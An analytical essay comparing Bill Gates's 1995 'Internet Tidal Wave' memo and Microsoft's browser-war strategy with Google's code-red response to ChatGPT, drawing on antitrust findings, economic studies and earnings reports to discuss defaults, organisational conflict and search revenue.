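# Bill Gates's 1995 "Internet Tidal Wave" memo as a precedent for Big Tech's turns to AI

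## What Gates's 1995 memo argued and why it was written

"The Internet Tidal Wave" is a memo that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief executive, sent to his senior executives on 26 May 1995. Gates told them that the internet now mattered more than anything else in the company's business and that every product group had to change its plans accordingly. The memo became public as an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, and writers have since used it as the example of a large technology company changing direction quickly. They now usually compare it to a company's turn to AI. Neowin's *Bill Gates' "Internet Tidal Wave" memo 28 years ago today* (2023) likened it to Microsoft's own AI push, and writers have drawn the same parallel with Google, which declared an internal emergency after ChatGPT appeared.

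### Microsoft and Netscape in 1995

Microsoft had little obvious reason to worry in 1995. Microsoft (1996) reported a profit of $1.45 billion on sales of $5.94 billion for the year to June 1995, and by its own count the company had 17,801 employees. About 100 million people used its operating system, Windows. Windows was a platform, a product on which other companies build their own. Its customers attracted software firms, whose programs attracted more customers. A few years later a US court, in a ruling published by PBS, put Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs above 95%.

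The threat came from the web browser, a program that fetches pages from the World Wide Web and displays them. Students and staff at the University of Illinois developed the first popular browser, Mosaic. In April 1994 one of its programmers, Marc Andreessen, and Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, started the company that became Netscape. About a year later, most people who browsed the web used Netscape's browser.

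Microsoft was the incumbent, a company that already dominates a market when a new technology arrives, and Netscape was the entrant, a newer company that builds its business on that technology. An incumbent can usually survive losing some sales to an entrant, but a platform shift, a change in which platform most users and developers rely on, is much harder to survive. Microsoft knew this because it had been the entrant in the 1980s, when IBM lost control of PC standards to it.

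A browser could start such a shift without looking like a rival, because it could first spread as an add-on that made a Windows PC more useful, whereas a new operating system has to beat Windows directly. The Department of Justice later made this point in the antitrust case.

### How the warning reached Gates

People were telling Gates about the internet well before 1995. Late in 1993 Rob Glaser warned that the closed online service Gates wanted to build would be like "building the last minicomputer", according to *Programming Windows*, a history on the technology site Thurrott. In January 1994 an engineer, James Allard, sent senior executives a memo urging them to build internet connections into Windows and move the planned service onto the internet, though he did not ask for a browser.

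A month later, snow stranded Gates's technical assistant, Steven Sinofsky, at Cornell University for two days. Sinofsky (1994), in *Computing at Cornell and the Internet*, described a campus of 22,000 people that had changed almost completely since his last visit. Students checked their grades and tuition balances online, and between classes they crowded into computer rooms to collect e-mail on floppy disks. He joined a black-and-white video conference, running at 3 to 12 frames a second, with people in four parts of the country. Apart from word processors and spreadsheets, the software was free. Cornell's computing staff did not know whether Windows could run TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocol. Sinofsky estimated that web content was growing by perhaps 3% a week, which compounds to more than fourfold in a year. His eleven suggestions included a way to view the web from Windows, and he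 asked Microsoft to work out why it could not open its own online service's content to the web.

In early April 1994 Gates spent a day discussing the internet with about 20 senior product leaders, and accounts differ on what they decided. The economists Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) write in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* that senior management rejected a formal proposal to build a browser that month. Microsoft would supply only the "plumbing", the parts of the operating system that connect a PC to the internet, and leave browsers to other firms. By contrast, in the *028. Pivotal Offsite* chapter of Sinofsky's memoir, Hardcore Software, Gates opens the day by saying that the only question is what to do about the internet, and the systems group includes a browser among its goals. Sinofsky regards that day, rather than the 1995 memo, as the real turn. Gates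 claimed in 1998 that he had decided at the meeting to build browsing into Windows. The Register's *How Bill Gates discovered the Web* pointed out that the date mattered in court because Netscape was only just coming into existence in April 1994.

The accounts are probably closer than they look. In his notes from the time, Sinofsky calls the recommendations preliminary, and in a later chapter of Hardcore Software, *029. Telling the Untold Story*, he says the commitment was to a browser some time after the first release of Windows 95. A goal with no date and hardly any staff is close to a refusal. Bresnahan and colleagues found that Microsoft did little internet development through 1994 and most of 1995.

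Microsoft's browser project came out of a group that Brad Silverberg, a senior manager, put together in the summer and autumn of 1994. The economists call the group's effort disobedient and secret, although Sinofsky describes the browser project as the official plan. One member, Ben Slivka, started full-time work that October on what became Internet Explorer. The group had few resources, so it licensed the Mosaic code instead of writing a browser from scratch.

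### Why Microsoft held back

The refusal was reasonable given what Microsoft's executives knew in 1994, and Bresnahan and colleagues argue that it was a rational choice that turned out wrong. Windows had 100 million users, while perhaps 4 to 6 million people were connected to any wide-area network. Many of those were scientists and engineers, an unlikely market for online shopping. Microsoft expected ordinary customers to come online with broadband, early in the next century, and it was already building the Microsoft Network (MSN, code-named Marvel) to sell to them. MSN was a closed service modelled on America Online, which then had just over two million member households, according to Hardcore Software's *024. Discovering Cornell is Wired*. Microsoft would set MSN's technical standards and put the MSN software on new PCs along with Windows 95.

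In the autumn of 1994 Gates went over the reasoning again. He doubted that anyone, including Microsoft, could make much money from applications built on open internet standards, and a university had produced the most popular browser. By his reasoning, the underlying networking software would help sell Windows no matter who made the browser.

This defends the April decision better than it defends the year that followed. Gates saw no profit in the internet, so he assigned almost nobody to study it, and Microsoft missed evidence that might have changed his mind. The assumption about timing was wrong, because people were willing to use the web over ordinary phone lines and the market grew without broadband. In *Inside Microsoft*, BusinessWeek's July 1996 cover story, Gates admitted that in 1993 he would have laughed at the idea of web addresses in most television advertisements.

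By the spring of 1995 Netscape had adopted a business strategy familiar to Microsoft. It let students and households download its browser free, charged businesses, and invited other firms to write programs that worked with it. In April Paul Maritz, a senior Microsoft executive, described how the browser could become "a real 'platform'", in a passage the Department of Justice later quoted. If enough people used it, publishers would design for its special features, which would attract more users.

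Gates gave a more everyday example in an e-mail that Luu (2022) copied from the trial exhibits. He had watched someone track a parcel on FedEx's web page. FedEx only had to put up a page to offer this on the web, but to offer it on MSN, it would have had to call Microsoft, negotiate terms and get the service running there.

That same April, Silverberg's group arranged an evening of web surfing for Gates, with instructions on where to go and what to look for. He spent most of the night browsing and sent the memo a month later.

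### The argument of the memo

Gates wrote that he had raised his estimate of the internet in several stages and now gave it the highest level of importance. He ranked it as the biggest development since the IBM PC of 1981 (Petri's *20 Years Later* (2015) reprints the full text). The first PCs had plenty of faults, and the companies that fought the PC standard often had good reasons, but they lost anyway because so much had grown up around it. Many engineers at Microsoft thought the web's formats were crude, and Gates was using the comparison to tell them that they could lose even if they were right.

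He then explained why the web would keep growing. Companies paid for the size of their connection, not how much they used it, so extra use cost almost nothing. New users attracted more content, which attracted more users, and by 1995 the web had enough of both to keep growing without Microsoft's help. Gates found it easier to look things up on the public web than on his own company's network. In ten hours of browsing he saw no Word documents, but he did see Apple's QuickTime videos and Adobe's PDF files, which people could open with free software on different kinds of computer. He warned that once a format was established, another would struggle even to become as popular.

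Netscape's 70% share of browser use let it decide which additions to the web's standards would catch on. Gates described its strategy as to "move the key API into the client to commoditize the underlying operating system". An API, or application programming interface, is a set of ready-made functions that programmers use for tasks such as drawing a window or saving a file. A program that calls Windows functions needs Windows, so its users do too. If the browser supplied the functions instead, the same program would run wherever the browser ran, including on a Macintosh or a Unix workstation. Buyers could then treat operating systems as interchangeable and choose the cheapest. According to The 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020), Andreessen "supposedly" boasted that Netscape would reduce Windows to a badly debugged set of device drivers.

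Gates also saw that the PC itself might be displaced. Internet enthusiasts were discussing a device that would be far cheaper than a PC and just powerful enough to browse the web, an idea he called "scary." Some of them had already taken it to Intel, the chipmaker, which was not interested.

### What Gates ordered

Gates wrote, "I want every product plan to try and go overboard on Internet features." He assigned Maritz to make Windows machines the best choice for the internet, and two other executives to find ways to make money from applications and content. He presented the first job as a way to protect and expand Microsoft's existing Windows business, and the second as a way to do the same for its existing Office business.

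Microsoft planned to sell its first browser in an add-on pack for Windows 95. Gates wanted to move it into Windows itself as soon as possible and get PC makers to ship it preinstalled, since he did not expect a decent browser alone to win people away from Netscape. He also wanted fewer browsers inside Microsoft. He named seven products that could do some of a browser's job, including Word and PowerPoint, and added that there were many others. "Without unification we will lose to Netscape/HotJava," he wrote. (HotJava was a browser from Sun Microsystems, which made Unix computers and the Java programming language.) The Register noticed a tension between this goal and telling every group to go overboard, which is likely to produce more overlapping projects.

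Near the end, Gates described the general method as "first embrace the Internet and then extend it". According to Sinofsky's notes, Gates had used the same two verbs at the April 1994 meeting. Embracing meant supporting public standards such as HTML, the format of web pages, in all of Microsoft's products. Extending meant adding Microsoft's own features to those standards and giving away the software that used them, so that a Windows PC would be more useful on the internet than any other machine.

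Gates said that MSN did not compete with the internet, but conceded that Microsoft would have to explain to publishers why they should use MSN instead of setting up their own web servers. "We don't have a clear enough answer to this question today," he wrote. He expected the web to offer much of MSN's content in equal or better form, and thought Microsoft might have to give MSN free to people who paid another company for their internet connection. A year earlier, the prospect of profits from MSN had been a main reason Microsoft left the browser to other companies.

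### Slivka's memo, a day later

On 27 May Slivka finished the fifth version of *The Web is the Next Platform* (1995). The paper went further than Gates had, predicting that the web would grow into a platform to "rival -- and even surpass" Windows. Slivka's nightmare was a $500 "WebMachine" that plugged into a television and competed with a $2,000 Windows PC, in a country where two-thirds of homes had no PC. He called MSN's technical choices unfortunate and thought the service would have been much further along if it had started from the web.

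He also explained why Microsoft had been slow to agree on anything. The Word team saw the web as a store of documents in a poor format, the MSN team saw it as an online service with weak protocols, and the server team saw it as a place to sell servers. Only his own browser team treated it as a platform for applications.

The Register's *Selling the Web to Bill* judged that Slivka understood the web far better than Gates did. That seems right about MSN. But Slivka thought the web might surpass Windows as a platform, and his remedy was to make Windows the best machine for viewing it. His table of business opportunities put the market for browsers at zero or close to it, because the browser was meant to sell Windows. Even so, Slivka (2017) recalled in *The Web is the Next Platform*, a blog post with the same title as his memo, that Gates and fellow executive Steve Ballmer "were not delighted"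 to read about the decline of Windows a few months before Windows 95 came out.

### How the forecasts turned out

Gates predicted the direction of the online business well. He wrote that every online service would have to become a place on the internet that offered something extra, and by July 1996 Microsoft was preparing to relaunch MSN as a website. He saw that the amount of free material online would make it hard to charge readers and push publishers towards advertising. He also correctly expected virtually every PC to connect to the internet.

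Gates's predictions about network connections were less accurate. He predicted an explosion in the use of ISDN, a digital phone line that carried 128 kilobits a second, more than four times as much as the best modem he mentioned. Most homes instead went straight from modems to cable or DSL. Gates discussed cable modems but would not guess when the cable companies would pay for the upgrade. He also expected that within three years the network would guarantee enough capacity for each call or video to arrive on time, which the public internet never did. Faster connections and better software made online video possible without that guarantee. Gates had predicted both, though he thought of them as improvements to "hacks".

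Cheap web devices took longer to catch on than either memo implied. Sun and Oracle promoted stripped-down network computers in the late 1990s but failed to sell them. By 2015, as Petri observed, far more people were reaching the web from mobile devices than from PCs. Slivka later found his WebMachine "woefully modest" compared with a smartphone. He had also dismissed renting out servers as a low-margin business for phone and cable companies, but Amazon's cloud business earned $2.2 billion from it in the first quarter of 2019, at an operating margin of 29%.

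Gates treated search mainly as a feature, a way of indexing text that Office, the help system, MSN and future versions of Windows should share. He also recommended Yahoo to his executives for its catalogues and searching, and listed search engines, along with money transfer and directories, among the services in which MSN might lead. Slivka assigned search to the server team. Neither man connected it with the advertising money that Gates expected publishers to need, and in 2012 Bresnahan and colleagues listed search among the profitable internet markets in which Microsoft was not even particularly important.

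## How Microsoft carried out the turn to the internet, and what it cost

For three months after the memo, Microsoft's first priority was still Windows 95, which went on sale in August 1995. Outside programmers who might have worked with Microsoft on the web had no plan to follow until 7 December, when Gates publicly presented the company's internet strategy and announced partnerships with several internet firms. Bresnahan and colleagues think the late start left Microsoft with "no legal way to win the browser war".

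### Building a browser outside Windows

Microsoft built its browser in a new unit, the Internet Platform and Tools Division, which grew to 4,500 people, equal to a quarter of the company's staff in June 1995. Microsoft kept the division separate from the Windows group to let it work faster. The company normally spent several years on a product, consulting widely and planning how customers would move from one version to the next. Netscape worked much faster, so the new division added features in response to what Netscape did. Gates and his senior team still watched the division closely and often overruled it.

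Microsoft was trying to be a strong second, an incumbent that enters a market late, copies the leader and uses its existing advantages to overtake it. It started far behind Netscape. The Justice Department's *The widespread use of non-Microsoft Internet browsers* is part of the findings that the government asked the court to adopt, so it presents one party's case. It cites testimony by Netscape's chief executive that the company had distributed 15 million browsers by the end of 1995 and earned about $45 million from them. It also quotes an April 1996 planning memo in which Microsoft executive Brad Chase called the situation "scary".

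Internet Explorer 1 appeared in July 1995, seven months after Netscape's browser, Navigator, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact*. Microsoft had made it by hastily changing the licensed Mosaic code. Netscape's programmers had rewritten their browser from scratch and tested it with many users, and hardly anyone had a reason to prefer Microsoft's. An elite Microsoft team then narrowed the gap with each release. Version 3, released in August 1996, was only modestly behind Navigator. Version 4 had nearly caught up when it became available for all computers in the winter of 1998, about two and a half years after version 1.

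### Getting the browser onto PCs

Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge who tried the government's antitrust case, wrote in his 1999 findings that Microsoft's executives, like Gates in the memo, doubted that a good browser would be enough, even a free one (the Justice Department put this part of the findings online as *Excluding Navigator from Important Distribution Channels*, 2006). Microsoft's research showed that people used whichever browser was easiest to reach and then seldom switched. Most people got their browser with a new PC or from the company that connected them to the internet. Downloading was slow and put beginners off, and people used fewer than 2% of the discs that companies mailed out in bulk.

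Microsoft therefore turned to default distribution, which means reaching users by having a product preinstalled or preselected in something they already use. In July 1995 it dropped its plan to sell Internet Explorer separately and included it in the copies of Windows 95 it licensed to PC makers. The licence barred them from removing it. They could add Netscape's Navigator, but a second browser confused beginners and required more testing, and PC makers paid for nearly all the customer support on their machines. Bresnahan and colleagues add that Microsoft threatened to retaliate against PC makers that shipped Navigator.

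In August 1996 Microsoft moved browser code into files that also ran other parts of Windows, so deleting those files would cripple the PC. Jackson concluded that this was the main purpose of the change. In late 1995 Chase had written that Microsoft would make "running any other browser" a "jolting experience".

The turn to the internet also disrupted the Windows business. In December 1996 and January 1997, James Allchin, a senior executive, told Maritz that Microsoft could not win by copying a rival with 80% of the market and had to make more use of Windows. Maritz agreed to hold back Windows 98 until Internet Explorer 4 was ready to be included. PC makers (OEMs) wanted the new Windows for the back-to-school and Christmas seasons and needed it to sell new kinds of hardware. Maritz wrote that waiting was "the only thing that makes sense even if OEMs suffer".

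### The arithmetic of defaults

A default can overturn a large lead without persuading a single person to switch, as long as enough new users are arriving. A simplified illustration shows how. Suppose that everyone already online stays with the entrant's browser for good. The number of users grows by a fraction g each year, and a share d of the newcomers keep the incumbent's browser because it came with their computer. After t years the incumbent's share of all users is:

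d × (1 − (1 + g)^−t)

The part in the outer brackets is the fraction of users who arrived after the start. If d is 0.8 and the number of users doubles every year, the incumbent has 40% of them after one year, 60% after two and 70% after three. With growth of only 10% a year, it has about 20% after three years. The incumbent passes 50% in about 17 months in the fast-growing market and in a little over ten years in the slow one. The same default therefore gains the incumbent far more share when most of the eventual users have yet to arrive.

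The incumbent's share can never rise above d. Jackson used the same reasoning to explain why Microsoft watched new users so closely, noting that a browser with half of all use but only 30% of new use will drift down towards 30%. By February 1998, according to Microsoft's own data, Internet Explorer had 62% of the new internet connections of the previous six months. If d is 0.6 and the number of users doubles yearly, the formula puts the incumbent's share at 50% after a little over two and a half years, which is roughly how long Microsoft took. The match is partly luck, because Microsoft's share of newcomers must have been much lower in early 1996, and it also found ways to reach people who were not buying a new PC.

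### The internet providers and AOL

Microsoft needed those other ways because most PCs in 1995 ran older versions of Windows, and internet providers were giving their customers Navigator. Most of these providers were small, and Microsoft paid them to distribute only Internet Explorer. It could not do the same with America Online (AOL), the largest. Jackson (1999), in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, found that Microsoft's executives saw a deal with AOL as a way to capture much of this distribution channel "in a single coup".

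AOL wanted a place on the Windows desktop, the screen people saw when they started their PC, rather than money. Microsoft made PC makers display MSN's icon prominently there, and it had promised MSN's staff that it would keep favouring them. It refused AOL at first and offered other things, including cash. AOL then signed a contract with Netscape but left open which browser its subscribers would get by default, and Gates and Ballmer gave in. AOL made Internet Explorer the default, and Microsoft let PC makers show AOL's icon on the desktop.

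Many of MSN's employees quit over the following year as the service lost ground to AOL. Bresnahan and colleagues say nobody can know whether MSN would have met its goals without the deal. Gates had already admitted in the memo that MSN's case to publishers was weak, so Microsoft may have given up less than MSN's staff believed.

### How far the shares moved, and why

Jackson reported the results in another part of the findings, which the Justice Department published as *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share* (2006). Between early 1996 and the late summer of 1998, Navigator fell from above 70% of all browser use to around 50%, and Internet Explorer rose from about 5% to around 50%. A company that delivered web advertisements and logged which browser displayed them recorded much the same shift. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, preferred a survey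 that showed Navigator holding steady through most of 1997 while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and its figures for 1996 contradicted what Microsoft's own executives believed.

The reason Internet Explorer gained users is less clear than the size of the gain. Jackson accepted that Microsoft could not have won them with a bad browser, and he found that by late 1996 the average user could see no significant difference between Internet Explorer and Netscape's browser. But Internet Explorer never became so much better that large numbers of Netscape's users had a reason to switch, and an internal Microsoft review called version 4 "fundamentally not compelling".

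Gates gave a different account in *AOL-NSCP and why consumers shouldn't pay for browsers*, a December 1998 e-mail that Microsoft passed to the Associated Press during the trial. He wrote that the first browsers in Windows got little use, and that Microsoft's share rose only when its browser won the overwhelming majority of reviews. He denied that anyone had shut Netscape out, arguing that the company could distribute its own browser over the internet and was now worth $4 billion.

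The timing counts against him, because Internet Explorer began gaining quickly after version 3, months before version 4 became the first to win a significant number of reviews. That doesn't prove that distribution was responsible. Version 3 came out in the same month as the edition of Windows that bundled the browser, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The internal e-mails between Allchin and Maritz are better evidence, because the two executives wrote them before the outcome was known and did not expect to win on quality.

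### United States v. Microsoft

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. After a 76-day trial, Judge Jackson ruled in April 2000 that the company had broken the law by protecting its operating-system monopoly through anticompetitive means, trying to monopolise the browser market, and tying its browser to Windows. He rejected a fourth claim, about exclusive contracts. In June he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company and an applications company.

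Microsoft responded to the findings by quoting a paragraph in which Jackson acknowledged benefits to the public. He found that competition from Internet Explorer had pushed Netscape to improve Navigator, and that the free browser in Windows had made more people familiar with the internet.

Seven appeal judges decided the case in June 2001 in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). They upheld part of the first ruling, so Microsoft remained liable for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, but they reversed the second. They sent the tying claim back to the lower court, which would have to weigh the harm against the benefits instead of treating the practice as automatically illegal. They also threw out the break-up order, partly because Jackson had refused to hear evidence on it and partly because he had given secret interviews to reporters during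 the case. They found no actual bias but assigned the case to another judge, and Microsoft was never broken up.

The appeal judges also remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By the time they ruled, the browser war had been over for years, and no court order could have restored Netscape's position.

### Why the browser went back to Windows

Microsoft stopped running its internet division as a separate organisation soon after releasing Internet Explorer 3, when the browser had begun to look like the winner. Bresnahan and colleagues attribute this to diseconomies of scope, the costs that arise when one company runs two businesses that need to use the same asset in different ways. Sharing an asset usually saves money, and when it doesn't, a company can often buy a second factory or hire a second sales force. But it cannot buy a second reputation, and the economists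 call assets of this kind "necessarily shared".

At Microsoft the asset was its reputation with software developers. Programmers choosing what to build on wanted to know what Microsoft would support in the years ahead. The browser division needed to tell them it would be open web standards on every kind of computer, because otherwise they would stay with Netscape, while the Windows division needed to tell them it would be Windows, preferably the newest version. Developers heard both messages, and each made the other harder to believe. Microsoft's harsh contracts with PC makers made it even harder for the company to appear open.

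The conflict showed up in ordinary product decisions. The browser division wanted Internet Explorer to run on old versions of Windows and on the Macintosh, because many of Netscape's users had those systems. The Windows division wanted good new software to run only on Windows 95, so that people would upgrade. It also disliked programs that ran inside a browser, even Microsoft's own, because they did not need Windows.

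While Netscape was a threat, Microsoft's senior managers mostly sided with the browser division. Afterwards they put the Windows division in charge, rather than keeping both businesses going or rebuilding the whole company around the web. Promises to keep the browser working on other companies' systems lapsed. Windows engineers complained about inheriting code that had been rushed out to compete with Netscape, and many of the people who had pushed for the internet left, including Silverberg and Slivka.

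IBM had gone through something similar a decade earlier. In 1980 it let a group in Boca Raton, Florida, build a personal computer under the group's own rules, with parts from outside suppliers and sales through shops such as Sears. By 1984 the PC business had revenues of more than $4 billion and would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But when a home model, the PCjr, failed publicly, the mainframe divisions worried that it would hurt their reputation for reliability. IBM's sales force also resented losing commissions to shops. By early 1985 IBM had taken away the group's independence. It later tried to move customers to a proprietary design that suited its mainframes, and in 1988 rival PC makers agreed on their own standard.

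An older explanation for such retreats is cannibalisation, where the new product would take sales from the incumbent's old one. The economists distinguish this from their own account, and IBM is their better evidence because PCs were not yet replacing mainframes when the fight over reputation began. Microsoft's case is less clear because the browser helped sell Windows in the short run but could have made it replaceable in the long run. Managers who cared only about cannibalisation might therefore have made the same decision.

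Organisational habit is the other main rival explanation. In *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"*, published with the study, Dosi (2012) praised the history and accepted that the old and new businesses were badly matched. But he put more weight on what a company has learned to do, how its managers see the world and who holds power inside it, all of which change slowly. He objected to the economists' suggestion that the outcome was a rational choice, comparing it to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss, Voltaire's philosopher, who believed that whatever happens must be for the best. He thought IBM could probably have set up a holding company that owned both businesses without coordinating them, though this would have gone against everything IBM was used to.

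Dosi is right that the history does not need the claim about rationality. The economists say they cannot know whether an independent browser business would have been more profitable. But habit alone does not easily explain how Microsoft built a fast-moving division of 4,500 people, which shows that it could work in the new way when it had to. The shared reputation explains why working that way had drawbacks for the company, and habit may help explain why managers were so quick to stop accepting them.

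### What Microsoft won and lost

When the study came out in 2012, Internet Explorer was still the most widely used browser, and Windows and Office still dominated their markets. But Microsoft had missed search, social networking, smartphones and nearly every other lucrative online business of the previous decade, with gaming the main exception. It also did not lead in online shopping and content, which it had hoped to dominate through MSN. Its reputation for controlling its partners helped free, open-source software such as Linux and Apache, which anyone may modify, gain ground on servers.

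The economists blame much of this on the decision to put Windows first, and the departure of so many internet specialists makes that plausible. But they can't show that a separate division would have built a better search engine than Google or a better social network than Facebook. By their own account, Microsoft's managers chose to protect the two largest profit streams ever created.

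## Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot had 100 million users two months later. Google was now the incumbent, with search bringing in more than $160 billion a year, about 60% of its parent company Alphabet's revenue. Unlike Microsoft with the browser, Google was not behind on the technology. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the neural-network design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017. By 2021 Google also had its own chatbot, LaMDA, whose conversation Kahn (2023) called "superlative" in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*.

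### Why Google kept its chatbot to itself

Google's executives worried about the company's reputation. LaMDA sometimes gave false, biased or disturbing answers, and people expect a search engine to be right. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether Google was losing its lead to less cautious companies. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who ran the AI division, replied that Google had more to lose from mistakes than a start-up did, according to Gizmodo.

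A chatbot was also a poor fit for Google's business. Google earns money when people click on ads next to its search results, and a single written answer leaves less room for ads and less reason to click. Search Engine Land, drawing on a Wall Street Journal article, wrote that a program that condensed many websites into one paragraph could also cut traffic to those sites and worsen Google's long quarrel with the news industry.

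Chatbot answers were also expensive to produce. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Morgan Stanley estimated that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent, so a chatbot's answer would cost about two cents. At 8.5 billion searches a day, Google's revenue came to about five cents a search. Even with no loss of advertising, an answer would have used up some 40% of what the average search earned, which Google could have afforded on some searches but hardly on all of them.

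Pichai still gives reliability as the reason for waiting, most recently in remarks in the Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He was already talking about the risk of mistakes in December 2022, so he didn't invent the explanation afterwards. But chatbots were still unreliable when Google opened its own to the public three months later. ChatGPT had changed the situation by showing that people would put up with errors. Jack Krawczyk, who had wanted to use LaMDA in Google's voice assistant, told Kahn that Google had been waiting for a signal that users were ready and began to see one in the autumn of 2022. By October 2025 Pichai was giving OpenAI credit for launching first, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

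Microsoft's executives had misjudged how soon ordinary people would use the web. Google's executives made a narrower mistake. They knew the new technology well but underestimated how willing the public would be to forgive its flaws.

### What the code red ordered

On 21 December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a code red, an internal signal that a rival's product was an emergency and that staff must be redirected. The Times, which had obtained a memo and an audio recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of several groups and that people from research, trust and safety, and other divisions were moving to AI prototypes and products. A second Times report, on 20 January 2023, described Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products that year and to demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features.

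Pichai had also asked for help from Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up day-to-day management in 2019. Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that the two met executives to discuss AI strategy. Brin reportedly went back to writing code.

Reports from the time suggest that Google redirected only part of its work to AI. In an internal memo that CNBC obtained and Fortune (2023) quoted, Google asked one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Some retellings describe a broader shift. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company* describes Google asking teams to pause their existing projects and work entirely on AI.

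Pichai told a Times podcast in 2023 that he never instituted a code red, though he had been "asking teams to move with urgency". The Times had attributed the declaration to Google's management, so both accounts could be true if another executive used the phrase. Journalists have continued to credit Pichai with it, including Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

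Google has published nothing like Gates's memo. Pichai had already called Google an "A.I.-first" company in 2016, so he had no new priority to announce and instead asked for products sooner.

### From Bard to Gemini 4

Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. The team's leader, Sissie Hsiao, told Wired that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", as Quartz reported. Google announced the chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, just before Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. In a screenshot in the announcement, Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope on Earth had taken them in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported the error.

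Google opened Bard to the public in March as an experiment and described it as "a creative collaborator" rather than a search tool. This partly protected the search engine's reputation from an unreliable product. Shared assets of this kind had caused Microsoft a lot of trouble.

The threat from Bing faded quickly. By July 2023 Google's share of searches had edged up to 93.1%, while Bing's was still about 2.8%. ChatGPT was a bigger problem, with 1.8 billion website visits in June compared with Bard's 142.6 million. Its popularity also gave OpenAI more conversations to learn from. Developers improve a chatbot by asking people to rate its answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. Google hired contractors to rate answers, and one told the Washington Post that they had as little as five minutes to assess detailed answers on subjects such as the origins of the Civil War.

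In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, into Google DeepMind. The new laboratory developed Gemini, a family of models that Google introduced that December, and in February 2024 Google renamed Bard after it. Later that month Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, because it had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had overcorrected for early prototypes that, according to Android Authority, produced racial stereotypes.

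In May 2024, Google added AI Overviews, short written answers above the usual links, to its search engine for everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a small rock every day. The first came from a joke on the forum Reddit and the second from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google had kept LaMDA inside the company for fear of this kind of embarrassment, but this time it restricted the feature and kept it available.

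In October 2024 Pichai moved the team behind the Gemini app out of the division that ran search and into Google DeepMind. Microsoft had done the reverse after Internet Explorer 3, when it handed the browser to the Windows division.

By March 2025, about 28 months after ChatGPT's release, Gemini models ranked alongside OpenAI's near the top of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and within two weeks OpenAI had declared a code red of its own. Google therefore took between 28 months and three years to reach rough parity, depending on the test. Internet Explorer came close to matching Netscape about three years after Netscape's first release. The two cases are too different for the similar timing to mean much, but inventing the transformer does not seem to have saved Google much time.

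Google has kept up since. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. By late October, a Gemini 4 model called Carbon led one index of AI models, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

### Placing Gemini in Google's products

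In 1995 Microsoft reached users mainly through the Windows PC, while Google had several routes to users and put Gemini into all of them. It added AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with the search engine. On Android phones it began replacing the older Google Assistant with Gemini, and in September 2025 it started building Gemini into the Chrome browser for desktop users in the United States. In Workspace, its office software, Google first sold the AI features separately, then in January 2025 included them in business plans and raised the price. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall the Gemini app on its devices.

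The Gemini app had 1 billion monthly users by October 2026, 350 million more than a year earlier. AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by July.

These figures are weak evidence that a billion people prefer Gemini. Someone who opens the app once a month counts as a user, and AI Mode is part of a search engine that people already used. Google has since combined AI Mode and AI Overviews into one search experience, so the count will be even weaker evidence of what people chose. Daily use is better evidence, and Pichai said in July that the app's daily users had tripled in a year.

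Defaults may also be weaker here than they were for browsers. The earlier arithmetic was based on the assumption that each newcomer settles on one browser. But a person can read Gemini's answer at the top of a search page and still ask ChatGPT the next question, so Google can gain a user without OpenAI losing one.

### What AI answers did to search revenue

Google's search revenue has kept growing, although many people predicted it would collapse when ChatGPT appeared. It rose 17% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*, and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, when Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that people loved the AI features and were coming back to search more. Growth was 17% in the second quarter and 12% in the third. Third-quarter search revenue was $63.35 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*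 (2026). At that rate, annual search revenue would be more than 50% higher than in 2022.

It is harder to say whether AI caused the growth. Pichai says it did, and he reported in October that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years. But he has an obvious interest in that explanation, and nobody can observe what search would have earned without AI.

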